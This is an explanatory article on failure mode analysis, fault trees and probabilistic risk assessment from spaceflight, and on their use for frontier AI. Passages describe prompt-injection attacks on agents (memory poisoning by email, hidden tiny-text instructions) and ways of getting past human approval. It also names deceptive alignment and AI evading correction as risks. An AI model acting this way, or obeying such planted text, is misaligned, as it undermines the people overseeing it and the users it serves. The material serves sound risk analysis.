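# Pre-deployment failure analysis and catastrophic-risk assessment: methods from spaceflight and engineering, and their use for advanced AI

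## What is assessed before a dangerous technology is used

Pre-deployment risk assessment means working out, before people use a technology, how it could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and whether the benefits justify the risk. It matters most when the first accident could be catastrophic, as with a nuclear reactor or a crewed rocket. Many of its methods grew out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s, and the nuclear industry then developed them further. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have recently adopted parts of them, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) judges that the uptake is still limited.

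### Hazards, failures and accidents

A failure mode is a specific way in which a part or function can fail, such as a valve in a rocket's fuel line sticking open. If fuel then collects in the engine compartment, the rocket has a hazard, which is a condition of a system that can lead to harm if other circumstances are unfavourable. A spark would be such a circumstance, and the resulting explosion would be the accident.

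A hazard differs from an accident in that the designers can control it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind, but they can prevent the release, so they treat the release as the hazard. The handbook also warns against confusing hazards with their causes. "Engine failure" does not belong on a list of hazards, because an analyst who starts from broken parts will tend to miss cases where the whole system becomes dangerous while every part works.

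Assessors also estimate how likely an accident is and how severe its consequences would be. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military projects, defines four categories of severity and six levels of probability, and provides a grid that gives the level of risk for each combination. An accident that is "catastrophic" but "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million, counts as a medium risk. The grid is quick to use and lets a project team rank hundreds of hazards. However, the top severity category begins at a single death or ten million dollars of damage, so a crash that kills one test pilot and an explosion that destroys a town are in the same category unless the team obtains approval to define its own.

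### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that keeps more of the information and has become very common in engineering. On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario *s* forms a triplet with its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets, *R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by the same three questions in its glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis*.

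The table illustrates the definition with invented figures for a rocket. The scenarios run from mildest to worst, and the last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom.

| Scenario | Probability per flight | Loss (millions of dollars) | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false sensor reading ends the mission early | 0.04 | 100 | 0.05 |
| An engine fails and the crew escapes from the falling rocket | 0.009 | 500 | 0.01 |
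| The rocket explodes and kills the crew | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

Plotting the last column against the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. (They also allow for counting deaths and money separately; a single column keeps the arithmetic short.)

Engineers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected loss, by multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives this as an often-used definition of risk. For the rocket, the expected loss is 4 + 4.5 + 2 = 10.5 million dollars per flight. The explosion contributes the least, although it is the only scenario in which anyone dies. Halving the rate of false sensor readings would lower the total by 2 million dollars, as much as eliminating the explosion, so a manager who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer one improvement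 to the other.

This is why Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the whole curve and not its average. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. The average does make options easy to rank, and an analyst can give extra weight to the worst outcomes before adding them up. Kaplan and Garrick permit this step but warn that it loses a great deal of information. Weighting also does not fix a second weakness, which is that any error in the smallest probability carries over into the total. For rare disasters, that is usually the probability engineers know least about. If the explosion's true rate is one in a hundred flights instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss rises from 10.5 to 28.5 million dollars.

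### Chance and ignorance

An outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. Even if engineers knew that a type of engine fails once in a thousand flights, they could not predict which flight it would fail on. This random variation is called aleatory uncertainty. If the engineers do not know whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a hundred, they face epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. NRC guidance makes the same distinction for reactors, attributing aleatory uncertainty to the randomness of events and epistemic uncertainty to the way analysts have built their model.

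Kaplan and Garrick handle the two together by using "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. An analyst can then state a probability for each possible frequency. If the engineers give even odds to the two explosion rates, their probability of an explosion on the next flight is the average, 0.0055, though neither camp believes that is the true rate. After each flight, they can revise the odds using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. After a hundred flights without an explosion, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 50% to about 29%, and few crewed spacecraft designs have ever flown that many times.

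*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of NRC lecture slides, divides lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. For the rocket, parameter uncertainty would include uncertainty about the fuel valve's failure rate. Model uncertainty would include whether the equations for a spreading fire are right. Completeness uncertainty is harder to assess because it concerns accidents that nobody has put on the list.

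Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents from 1975, were worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that every alternative to building reactors also has an incomplete list of scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot justify rejecting reactors. They also argued that an analyst can add a line called "other" to the table and estimate its probability from the evidence, including the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. Both replies are sound but limited. The unlisted part may be larger for some options than for others, because unforeseen failures have had more chances to occur in a technology with decades of operation. For the same reason, the estimate for "other" rests on solid evidence after thousands of years of combined operation, but on little more than prior opinion when a machine has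 never run.

Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) observe in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that aerospace systems have consistently encountered accident scenarios that their designers either did not identify or underestimated. Their examples are the two Space Shuttles that NASA, the US space agency, lost with their crews. On Challenger, in 1986, hot gas escaped past a rubber seal and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, in 2003, a piece of insulating foam punctured the wing at launch, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Such scenarios tend to involve the organisation itself, or parts interacting in ways the engineers did not intend. Dezfuli and colleagues expect them to make up a significant share of the true risk during a system's early operation, when the calculated risk is based on the least experience.

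### From a list of failures to a decision

Work on a crewed rocket starts with a list of possible failures. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers make a table of how each part of a system can fail and what effect each failure would have. A fuel valve takes up several lines because it may stick open, stick shut, leak or respond late. At this stage, the Department of Defense also wants projects to search accident records, draw on experience with similar systems, and examine how people interact with the machine.

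Such a list does not show which failures are deadly in combination, so engineers also draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. For example, an explosion needs both fuel in the engine compartment and a spark. An event tree works forwards from a first failure through the success or failure of each safeguard. If a valve sticks open, the tree traces whether the leak detector works, whether a second valve cuts off the fuel, and whether the escape system carries the crew clear. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines these diagrams with data on how often parts fail to estimate how likely each accident is and how bad it would be.

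Engineers use the results to revise the design. The Department of Defense ranks the remedies by how well they work. The best remedy is a design without the hazard, followed by changes that make the accident rarer or milder, then devices that interrupt it, then warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and projects should avoid relying on these alone where the accident could be critical or catastrophic.

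Engineers then have to show by testing that each remedy is in place and works. They test the valve on a rig, the engine on a stand, and perhaps the whole rocket without a crew. They may gather all of this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Once the risk has been assessed, someone must decide whether to accept it. Kaplan and Garrick point out that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes a risk only for its benefits, and only if there is no safer way to get them. Dezfuli and colleagues explain that NASA also requires a spacecraft to meet a stated minimum level of safety and, beyond that, to be as safe as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification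 Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the formal steps for certifying NASA's crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit, except the Orion capsule and its launcher, which have their own rules. NASA first certifies the design for a class of missions, and in doing so accepts the remaining risk. Before each mission, it separately certifies that the hardware is ready to fly and will stay within the limits of that design.

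The assessment continues after launch. NASA must certify the design again if the system changes substantially or if an anomaly in flight exposes a gap in the earlier work.

### The stages of an AI model's life

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks with them, from translation to programming. It comes into being through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the vast set of numbers that determine its output. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. No engineer specifies the resulting abilities one by one, so developers have to discover them by evaluation: they give the model tasks and record what it does. (Risk managers use the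 same word for something else. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and evaluation there means comparing a risk with criteria that the organisation set beforehand.)

After training, and often while testing continues, the company that built a model begins using it internally, before or without releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment. Staff may have the model write software or run experiments. When a model is released publicly, customers usually reach it through the company's servers. Some developers publish the weights instead, which lets anyone with enough computing power run and alter the model.

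A rocket launch has one obvious point of commitment, which is lift-off. Ground tests are also dangerous, but until lift-off the crew can climb out, and everyone knows which decision the reviews are leading up to. The builders of an AI model commit themselves several times. Once training has produced the weights, they can be stolen. When the company connects the model to its own computers, the model's mistakes can do damage there, even if no customer uses it. Release through servers exposes the model to many strangers, although the company can still withdraw access. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. The system also keeps changing after release, because its capabilities depend, as Ziosi and colleagues note, on prompts, connected tools and the other software around it. A company that completes an assessment just before public release has therefore already made some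 of these decisions, and the assessment comes too early to inform the later ones.

The scope is also harder to fix. A rocket's designers know its mission, whereas Ziosi and colleagues hold that assessors of frontier AI must look beyond the intended uses to foreseeable misuse, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, has three main sources in developers' assessments, and the European Union's AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable models to assess risks of this kind:

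- Misuse: a person or group could use a model to help build biological or chemical weapons, or to attack computer systems that many people depend on.
- Misalignment: an AI system could pursue aims, or use means, that its developers did not intend, and resist or evade their attempts to correct it.
- Automated AI research: models could take over so much of the work of building their successors that capabilities grow faster than people can test and control them.

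Misuse does not fit the engineering vocabulary well. The Department of Defense defines an accident as unintentional, but a terrorist attack is deliberate. Leveson and Thomas avoid this problem by starting from losses, which they define as any harm that stakeholders find unacceptable, whoever or whatever causes it. Automated research can begin during internal deployment, so a review tied to public release could miss it.

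All three are mostly cases of epistemic uncertainty. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page from a project that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI, treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and on the danger it poses. The project uses analytical models, theory and expert judgement to assess harms without precedent. It also acknowledges that different assessors may assign inconsistent probabilities, that the method may miss risks nobody has foreseen, and that some assessments could be out of date soon after they are completed.

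## Listing failures part by part: failure mode and effects analysis

For each failure, an FMEA records the local effect on nearby equipment and the effect on the whole machine. Thomas (2015), in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, uses a crane's hoist motor as an example. If worn brushes stop the motor, the local effect is that the hoist cannot rise. A brake holds the hoist in place, so the effect on the whole crane is only that the load stays where it is.

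### A table for one valve

In this example, a crewed spacecraft must fire its engine to enter orbit around the Moon. The part being analyzed is the engine's fuel valve, and its function is to start and stop the flow of fuel on command. Analysts write down the function first because it determines what counts as a failure. A valve that takes two seconds to open has failed only if the engine needs fuel sooner. The entries below are invented.

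| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the engine | Effect on the spacecraft | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks open | Grit in the valve seat | Fuel flows after the shutdown command | Engine burns too long and the craft may hit the Moon | Loss of crew | Second valve in the same pipe |
| Sticks shut | Broken wire | Engine does not start | Craft flies past the Moon | Loss of mission | Second valve in a parallel pipe |
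| Leaks when shut | Worn seal | Fuel seeps into the engine compartment | Explosion if there is a spark | Loss of crew | Leak detector, second valve in the same pipe |
| Opens late | Low voltage | Engine starts late | Orbit is slightly wrong | Minor | Short correction burn |

The severity depends on when the failure happens. If the valve sticks shut when the crew needs the engine to leave lunar orbit, they cannot get home.

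The first two rows also call for opposite remedies, a problem that Thomas sets as an exercise. Suppose a valve sticks open once in a thousand uses and sticks shut equally often. With two valves one behind the other, both stick open only about once in a million uses, if their failures are independent. But the engine fails to start if either valve sticks shut, which happens about twice in a thousand uses. If the valves are on parallel pipes instead, the engine fails to start only about once in a million uses, but at least one valve sticks open about twice in a thousand.

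Backups can cause failures of their own. Thomas mentions a NASA investigation of pyrovalves (valves operated by a small explosive charge) that had failed to fire. The failures occurred when redundant valves were triggered simultaneously, and triggering them one at a time proved more reliable. An analyst could hardly have listed this failure in advance. Thomas judges that failure mode and effects analysis works best on standard parts with few, well-known failure modes. It also covers only one failure at a time.

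### From a military procedure to the Shuttle

The US military issued its first procedure for the method, MIL-P-1629, in 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that accounts of its origin differ. Some writers credit the carmaker Ford with inventing FMEA in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) brought the method to the Apollo programme, to find the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. The added "criticality analysis" ranks the failures. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced a 1974 standard for ships and applied to all its departments. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (2024) has issued a new handbook on the method for its own missions.

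On the Space Shuttle, the contractor for each major element carried out the analysis and assumed the worst effect that each failure could have. That effect determined the item's category:

| Criticality | Worst effect of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, but the item has a backup |
| 2 | Loss of mission |
| 2R | Loss of mission, but the item has a backup |
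| 3 | Anything else |

Items in the top four categories went on the Critical Items List, which covered hardware that did not meet NASA's design rules. Those rules required that a subsystem remain safe after a failure and that crews be able to check backups, including in flight where possible. NASA could redesign a listed item or grant a waiver, which was formal permission to fly with it. To get a waiver, engineers wrote a "retention rationale" that described the item's design, tests, inspections and failure history.

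The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) reproduces an entry from 1982 for the shock strut of the main landing gear. The strut was Criticality 1 because it had no backup and NASA would probably lose the vehicle if it broke on landing. The rationale for keeping it cites the weight and sink rate that the strut could bear, a fatigue test covering four times its expected life, and inspections between flights. It also notes that a nut had failed in drop tests and that engineers had since redesigned it in steel. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't include an estimate of the probability that a strut will break.

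### What the 1988 audit found

After the loss of Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission asked for an outside audit of NASA's review of these lists. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, appointed the committee that carried it out.

At the time of the accident, the Shuttle had 2,369 items in categories 1 and 1R. By November 1987, NASA put the number at 4,686. The number rose because NASA had told its analysts to extend the analysis down to individual components and to include pressure vessels, which they had previously left out. The increase did not mean that the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous. In the pumps and turbines of the main engines alone, the count rose from 8 to 67.

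NASA's instructions treated all these items equally. Its managers defended this because every item could destroy the vehicle. The committee answered that equal attention could harm safety by leaving senior managers less time for the failures most likely to kill. Before Challenger, the orbiters had experienced 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, and none had led to the worst case listed on its form. The committee also pointed to nuclear power, where an analysis typically finds several million sequences of events that could melt a reactor core, but five to ten account for 90% of the risk.

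The comparison with reactors is the better argument. Fifty-six harmless failures are evidence that a failure does not usually lead to the worst case, but they cannot be used to predict which item will be the exception.

NASA's forms did not contain enough information to rank the items by risk. In *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, a chapter of the audit, the committee notes that an FMEA does not indicate the probability of a failure or of each of its possible effects. NASA defined risk as a "chance" of loss, yet nobody formally estimated or recorded those chances. Engineers often had relevant test data and calculations, but used them to make qualitative judgments. The committee found no consistent criteria for granting waivers, and it thought the rationales were biased towards proving the design safe. Missing data could even strengthen the case for flying. For example, the rationale for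 Challenger's booster seals omitted existing evidence that temperature affected their erosion.

NASA also left out entire classes of causes. It performed no FMEA on software, excluded the Shuttle's primary structure because it trusted the safety margins, and did not appear to count human error as a cause of failure.

The committee recommended that NASA adopt probabilistic methods, though not as a substitute for engineering judgement. NASA introduced a procedure for ranking critical items mostly by judgement, and asked each project manager to name the 20 items that posed the greatest risk. The committee was unimpressed, partly because the ranking might not affect preparations for the next flight.

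### Multiplying scores

Many industries rank the rows of an FMEA by risk priority number. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a team rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and then multiplies the ratings.

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each scale commonly runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means that the failure is likely to go unnoticed. A catastrophic failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A minor fault that is more common and harder to detect might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A team that works from the highest score down would fix the minor fault first.

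That order could be right if the catastrophe were rare enough, but the scores are not enough to tell. They only rank failures, so a severity of 10 does not mean two and a half times as much harm as a severity of 4. Suppose the minor fault costs $10,000 and the catastrophe $2 billion, and each step on the other two scales represents a threefold change in likelihood. The minor fault is then 27 × 27 = 729 times as likely to occur and go undetected. But the catastrophe costs 200,000 times as much, so its expected loss is about 270 times as large, even though its priority number is less than half as high.

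The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) covers attempts to make the scoring more consistent. One method uses fuzzy logic, which allows a rating to belong partly to several categories, and another trains a neural network to predict the priority number. The network may end arguments between teams, but its predictions still have the problems that come from multiplying the ratings.

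Another option is to let severity determine the response. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) rates failures of AI agents by severity, probability and exposure (how widely and for how long the effects spread), then sorts them into four levels adapted from the Department of Defense's severity categories. A catastrophic failure halts the automated process, a critical one goes to a person before anyone relies on the result, a marginal one is checked by periodic sampling, and software handles the rest. Under this scheme, the rare catastrophe in the example would halt the process, and the minor fault would be left for periodic sampling.

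Boston and colleagues tried it on 220 runs of an early-stage agent system that checked accounting documents. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, which cut the human workload by a factor of 43. However, they had planted errors in some of the documents, and their monitors could not tell those documents from clean ones. Ranking cannot help with failures that are never listed. Ranking by severity also recreates the Shuttle's problem once thousands of entries reach the top level, so the entries within each level also need to be ranked by probability.

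### Starting from the process

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the 1960s, starts with what a process is supposed to do. A team goes through the process section by section and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. In a pipe that loads fuel into a rocket, "more flow" could overfill the tank, "less flow" could leave the rocket short of fuel, and "reverse flow" could push fuel back into the supply line. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

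Reverse flow might come from a broken pump, which an FMEA would also list, or from an operator opening a valve before the supply line is up to pressure, with every part in working order. HAZOP can catch the second case because it doesn't depend on a part breaking, but analysts need a clear account of what the process should be doing at each point.

### Failure lists for AI

Schmitt and colleagues, several of them at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, borrow guide words for an FMEA of machine learning. Their rows follow the eleven steps a team takes to develop a model, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, rather than treating the trained model as a part. For the data preparation step, for example, they use the guide word "missing" to identify badly handled gaps in the data, which can bias the model, and the remedy is a standard cleaning procedure. At deployment,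 one failure is having no way to return to an earlier version.

The method works because each step has a purpose that people can state and check. The first version barely covered how the finished vehicle might harm someone on the road. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added a preliminary step that analyses hazards of the whole system, with examples from self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. They also rewrote the criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

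Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, applied the method to AI agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) presents the results as a failure mode and effects analysis. The team tested agents, reviewed code and interviewed outside developers. It listed 27 failure modes. Ten are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, and 17 were known from other AI systems but matter more in agents. One of the 17 is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent stores and later follows. In a case study, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with such instructions to an AI assistant that manages a mailbox.

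The entries describe each failure, its effects and where it is likely to arise, but do not estimate its probability. Bryan and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. They also leave out failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless being part of an agent adds something new.

A year of attacks on working agents tested the list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the findings confirmed some predictions, refuted others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The team added seven categories. One covers agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, which an attacker can target by hiding instructions in text too small for a person to read. The list is still useful to testers, but because it needed seven new categories after a year, it cannot support a claim that all the dangerous failures have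 been found.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list twelve failure modes in a table with their causes, warning signs and controls, but no numerical scores. They also describe a case that a search for broken parts would miss, because no single component appears to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and gets the wrong result.

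### When the part is a trained network

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) fill in a row for the model itself. The component is an alignment mechanism, a method developers use to try to give a model the aims they intend. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

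| Column | Fuel valve | AI model, after Touzet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Valve | Alignment mechanism |
| Failure mode | Sticks open | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | Grit in the valve seat | Training rewards answers that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | Engine burns too long | Harmful actions that nobody asked for |
| Severity | Loss of crew | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Measurable on a test rig | "Low but non-zero" |
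| Detection | Fuel-flow sensor | Extremely unlikely |

The row names a serious possibility and a plausible cause. But the mechanism is a training procedure, not a part like a valve. Once training ends, its results are spread through the same weights the model uses to translate text and write programs, so an engineer cannot remove them and test them separately. Touzet and colleagues themselves observe that today's models are not assembled from individually interpretable components.

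Because the network has no separate parts, the analyst has to decide which column a problem belongs in. Touzet and colleagues enter deceptive alignment as a failure mode, whereas Bryan and colleagues class misalignment as an effect that other failures can produce. For a valve, the analyst could tell modes from effects by looking at the hardware. The network's function is also too broad for a short list of failures. A valve that has to let fuel through on command can fail in a handful of ways, but there is no natural end to the ways a network can fail to carry out whatever the user reasonably asks.

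The scores add little. For deceptive alignment, severity and detection both score 10, so the risk priority number is 100 times the occurrence score, which nobody knows. If occurrence scores 1, deceptive alignment ties with the minor fault that scored 4 × 5 × 5, and if it scores 5, the number is 500. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the row justifies substantial investment in further analysis and mitigation. That is reasonable, but the conclusion comes from the severity and the difficulty of detection, not from a measurement of the risk.

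An FMEA is more informative about the equipment around the network, such as its tools, passwords, stored memory and permissions. These have definite functions, and engineers can restrict them without knowing why the network might misbehave. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent as little authority as an untrusted account, with an independent check on its actions that the agent cannot switch off. These safeguards can fail too, so they need their own rows in the FMEA. In Microsoft's year of testing, bypassing human approval was the failure that attackers exploited most consistently. Attackers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to need review.

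## Computing accident probabilities, and how NASA's estimates compared with events

Engineers design rockets and reactors to survive most single failures, so a serious accident usually requires a combination of failures. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers these combinations, which an FMEA leaves out. NASA stopped calculating accident probabilities during the Apollo programme, resumed after the loss of Challenger, and in March 2026 declined to give a figure for Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon in more than fifty years.

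### Fault trees

*Reliability Analysis Technique Comparison, as Applied to the Space Shuttle* (Keisner, 2003) traces the fault tree to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which developed it in 1962 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. An analyst writes the accident at the top of the page, asks what would be enough to cause it, and then asks the same about each cause.

Take a fire in a rocket's engine compartment. It needs both fuel and a source of ignition, so the analyst connects these to the fire through an AND gate. The fuel could come from a leaking valve seal or a cracked pipe. Either is enough, so they meet at an OR gate. A damaged wire or an overheated pump bearing could light the fuel, which calls for another OR gate. The analyst stops on reaching events for which there is data. With invented probabilities per flight, the tree looks like this:

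- Fire in the engine compartment (AND)
  - Fuel in the compartment (OR)
    - Valve seal leaks: 0.01
    - Fuel pipe cracks: 0.002
  - Source of ignition (OR)
    - Damaged wire sparks: 0.02
    - Pump bearing overheats: 0.005

At an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. (The exact formula for the fuel, 1 − 0.99 × 0.998, gives 0.01198 instead of 0.012.) At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies them if the events are independent. The probability that fuel is present on a flight is therefore 0.012, the probability that ignition is present is 0.025, and the probability of a fire is 0.012 × 0.025 = 0.0003, or 3 flights in 10,000.

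The analyst can also use the tree to find its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that causes the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has four, each pairing a source of fuel with a source of ignition. Suppose someone then notices a battery next to the fuel pipe. If the battery bursts, it will cut the pipe and light the fuel by itself.

| Minimal cut set | Probability per flight |
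|---|---|
| Battery bursts | 0.00050 |
| Valve seal leaks and wire sparks | 0.00020 |
| Valve seal leaks and bearing overheats | 0.00005 |
| Pipe cracks and wire sparks | 0.00004 |
| Pipe cracks and bearing overheats | 0.00001 |

The battery bursts on one flight in 2,000, but this raises the total risk from 0.0003 to 0.0008. Moving the battery would remove more than half of the risk, while a perfect valve seal would remove less than a third. Even without probabilities, the engineers would have reason to look at the battery first, because its cut set has only one member, which means a burst alone can start a fire.

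### Event trees and bow-ties

Most fires in this example do not kill the crew, so the analyst draws an event tree to estimate the fraction that do. Suppose the fire detector works 95% of the time. When it does, the rocket's computer shuts off the fuel 90% of the time. If the fuel keeps flowing, the escape system carries the crew clear 90% of the time. But if the detector misses the fire, the escape starts late and works only half the time.

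Multiplying along each branch gives the frequency of each outcome. A million flights would have 800 fires:

| Fire detected? | Fuel shut off? | Crew escapes? | Cases per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No need | 800 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 684 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 800 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 68.4 |
| Yes | No | No | 800 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 800 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 20 |
| No | No | No | 800 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 20 |

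The crew dies in 27.6 of every million flights, or about 1 in 36,000. Most of those deaths follow a detector failure, even though the detector rarely fails. The result depends on using the probability at each branch given what has already happened. An analyst who instead assumed that the escape system works 90% of the time at every branch would get 1 in 86,000.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees. The fire is the knot in the middle, with the fault tree's causes on the left and the event tree's consequences on the right. Engineers mark the safeguards on the lines. Those on the left, such as inspecting the seal, prevent the fire, and those on the right limit the harm. Many bow-ties include no numbers, but they make it easy to see when several lines share a safeguard, or when safeguards on different lines depend on the same thing. For example, if the fire detector and the fuel shut-off use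 the same power supply, the analyst cannot treat their failures as independent.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The calculation then has two parts:

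- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate failures at the same time: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081

The total is 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. The pair fails almost eleven times as often as in the first calculation, and nearly all of its failures come from the shared cause. Analysts call the shared fraction the beta factor.

A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million demands, but the shared cause raises that to about once in 1,000. The engineers would do better to give one of the existing safeguards its own power supply, or to replace it with one of a different design.

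One of Apollo 13's two oxygen tanks ruptured on the way to the Moon and damaged the other, as Jones (2015) describes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*. The rupture resulted from a change of procedure on the ground, which had exposed heater switches rated for 28 volts to 65 volts. The switches fused shut, the tank overheated, and the heat damaged the insulation on a wire inside. Nuclear plants have had similar accidents. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling, including the backups.

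### Where the probabilities come from

Keisner considers test and flight data the most accurate source of failure rates. A new machine rarely has enough of either, so analysts also use calculations, data from similar equipment and expert judgement. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which advised NASA on the method after Challenger, recommends combining all of these with Bayes' theorem and acknowledges that this is partly an art.

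For example, suppose an older valve of similar design failed once in 200 uses, and engineers decide to give this record the same weight as 200 tests of the new valve. They then test the new valve 300 times without a failure. This makes one failure in 500, so their estimate falls from 0.005 to 0.002. If the new valve had failed once, the estimate would have been 0.004. For a common choice of starting distribution, Bayes' theorem reduces to adding up failures and trials in this way. The engineers have to judge how much weight to give the old record. If they gave it half as much, they would count it as half a failure in 100 uses, and their estimate after the same 300 tests would be 0.00125.

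Each input is a range of possible values. Analysts account for these ranges in the trees by having a computer draw a random value from each one, calculate the probability of the accident, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty in the answer, and it grows with each multiplication. If four inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 9.

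The errors are often not independent. Suppose two safeguards are of the same make, and engineers think their failure rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The average is 0.01, as in the earlier example. But the chance that both fail is the average of 0.001² and 0.019², which is 0.000181, nearly twice what the engineers would get by squaring the average. This happens even without a shared power supply, because the engineers don't know the failure rate and any error in their estimate applies to both safeguards.

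The National Academies wanted NASA to present its results as curves that show how confident analysts are in each possible rate of loss. A manager might learn, for instance, that analysts are 99% confident that the Shuttle's rate of loss is no higher than 1 in 100. The manager could also see from a wide curve that the problem may be a lack of knowledge, in which case more testing could help more than new hardware.

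### Apollo's pessimistic estimates

The early calculations for rockets were much simpler. Robert Lusser, an engineer who had worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb, showed that when every part of a system has to work, the system's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. A rocket with 1,000 such parts, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed on 37% of its flights. Lusser later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in the United States, calculated that its plan to reach the Moon would fail, and, as Jones recounts, went back to Germany.

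Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA assessment put Apollo's chance of success below 5%. According to another estimate from the time, 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. NASA's administrator thought the numbers could do "irreparable harm" and ended the work.

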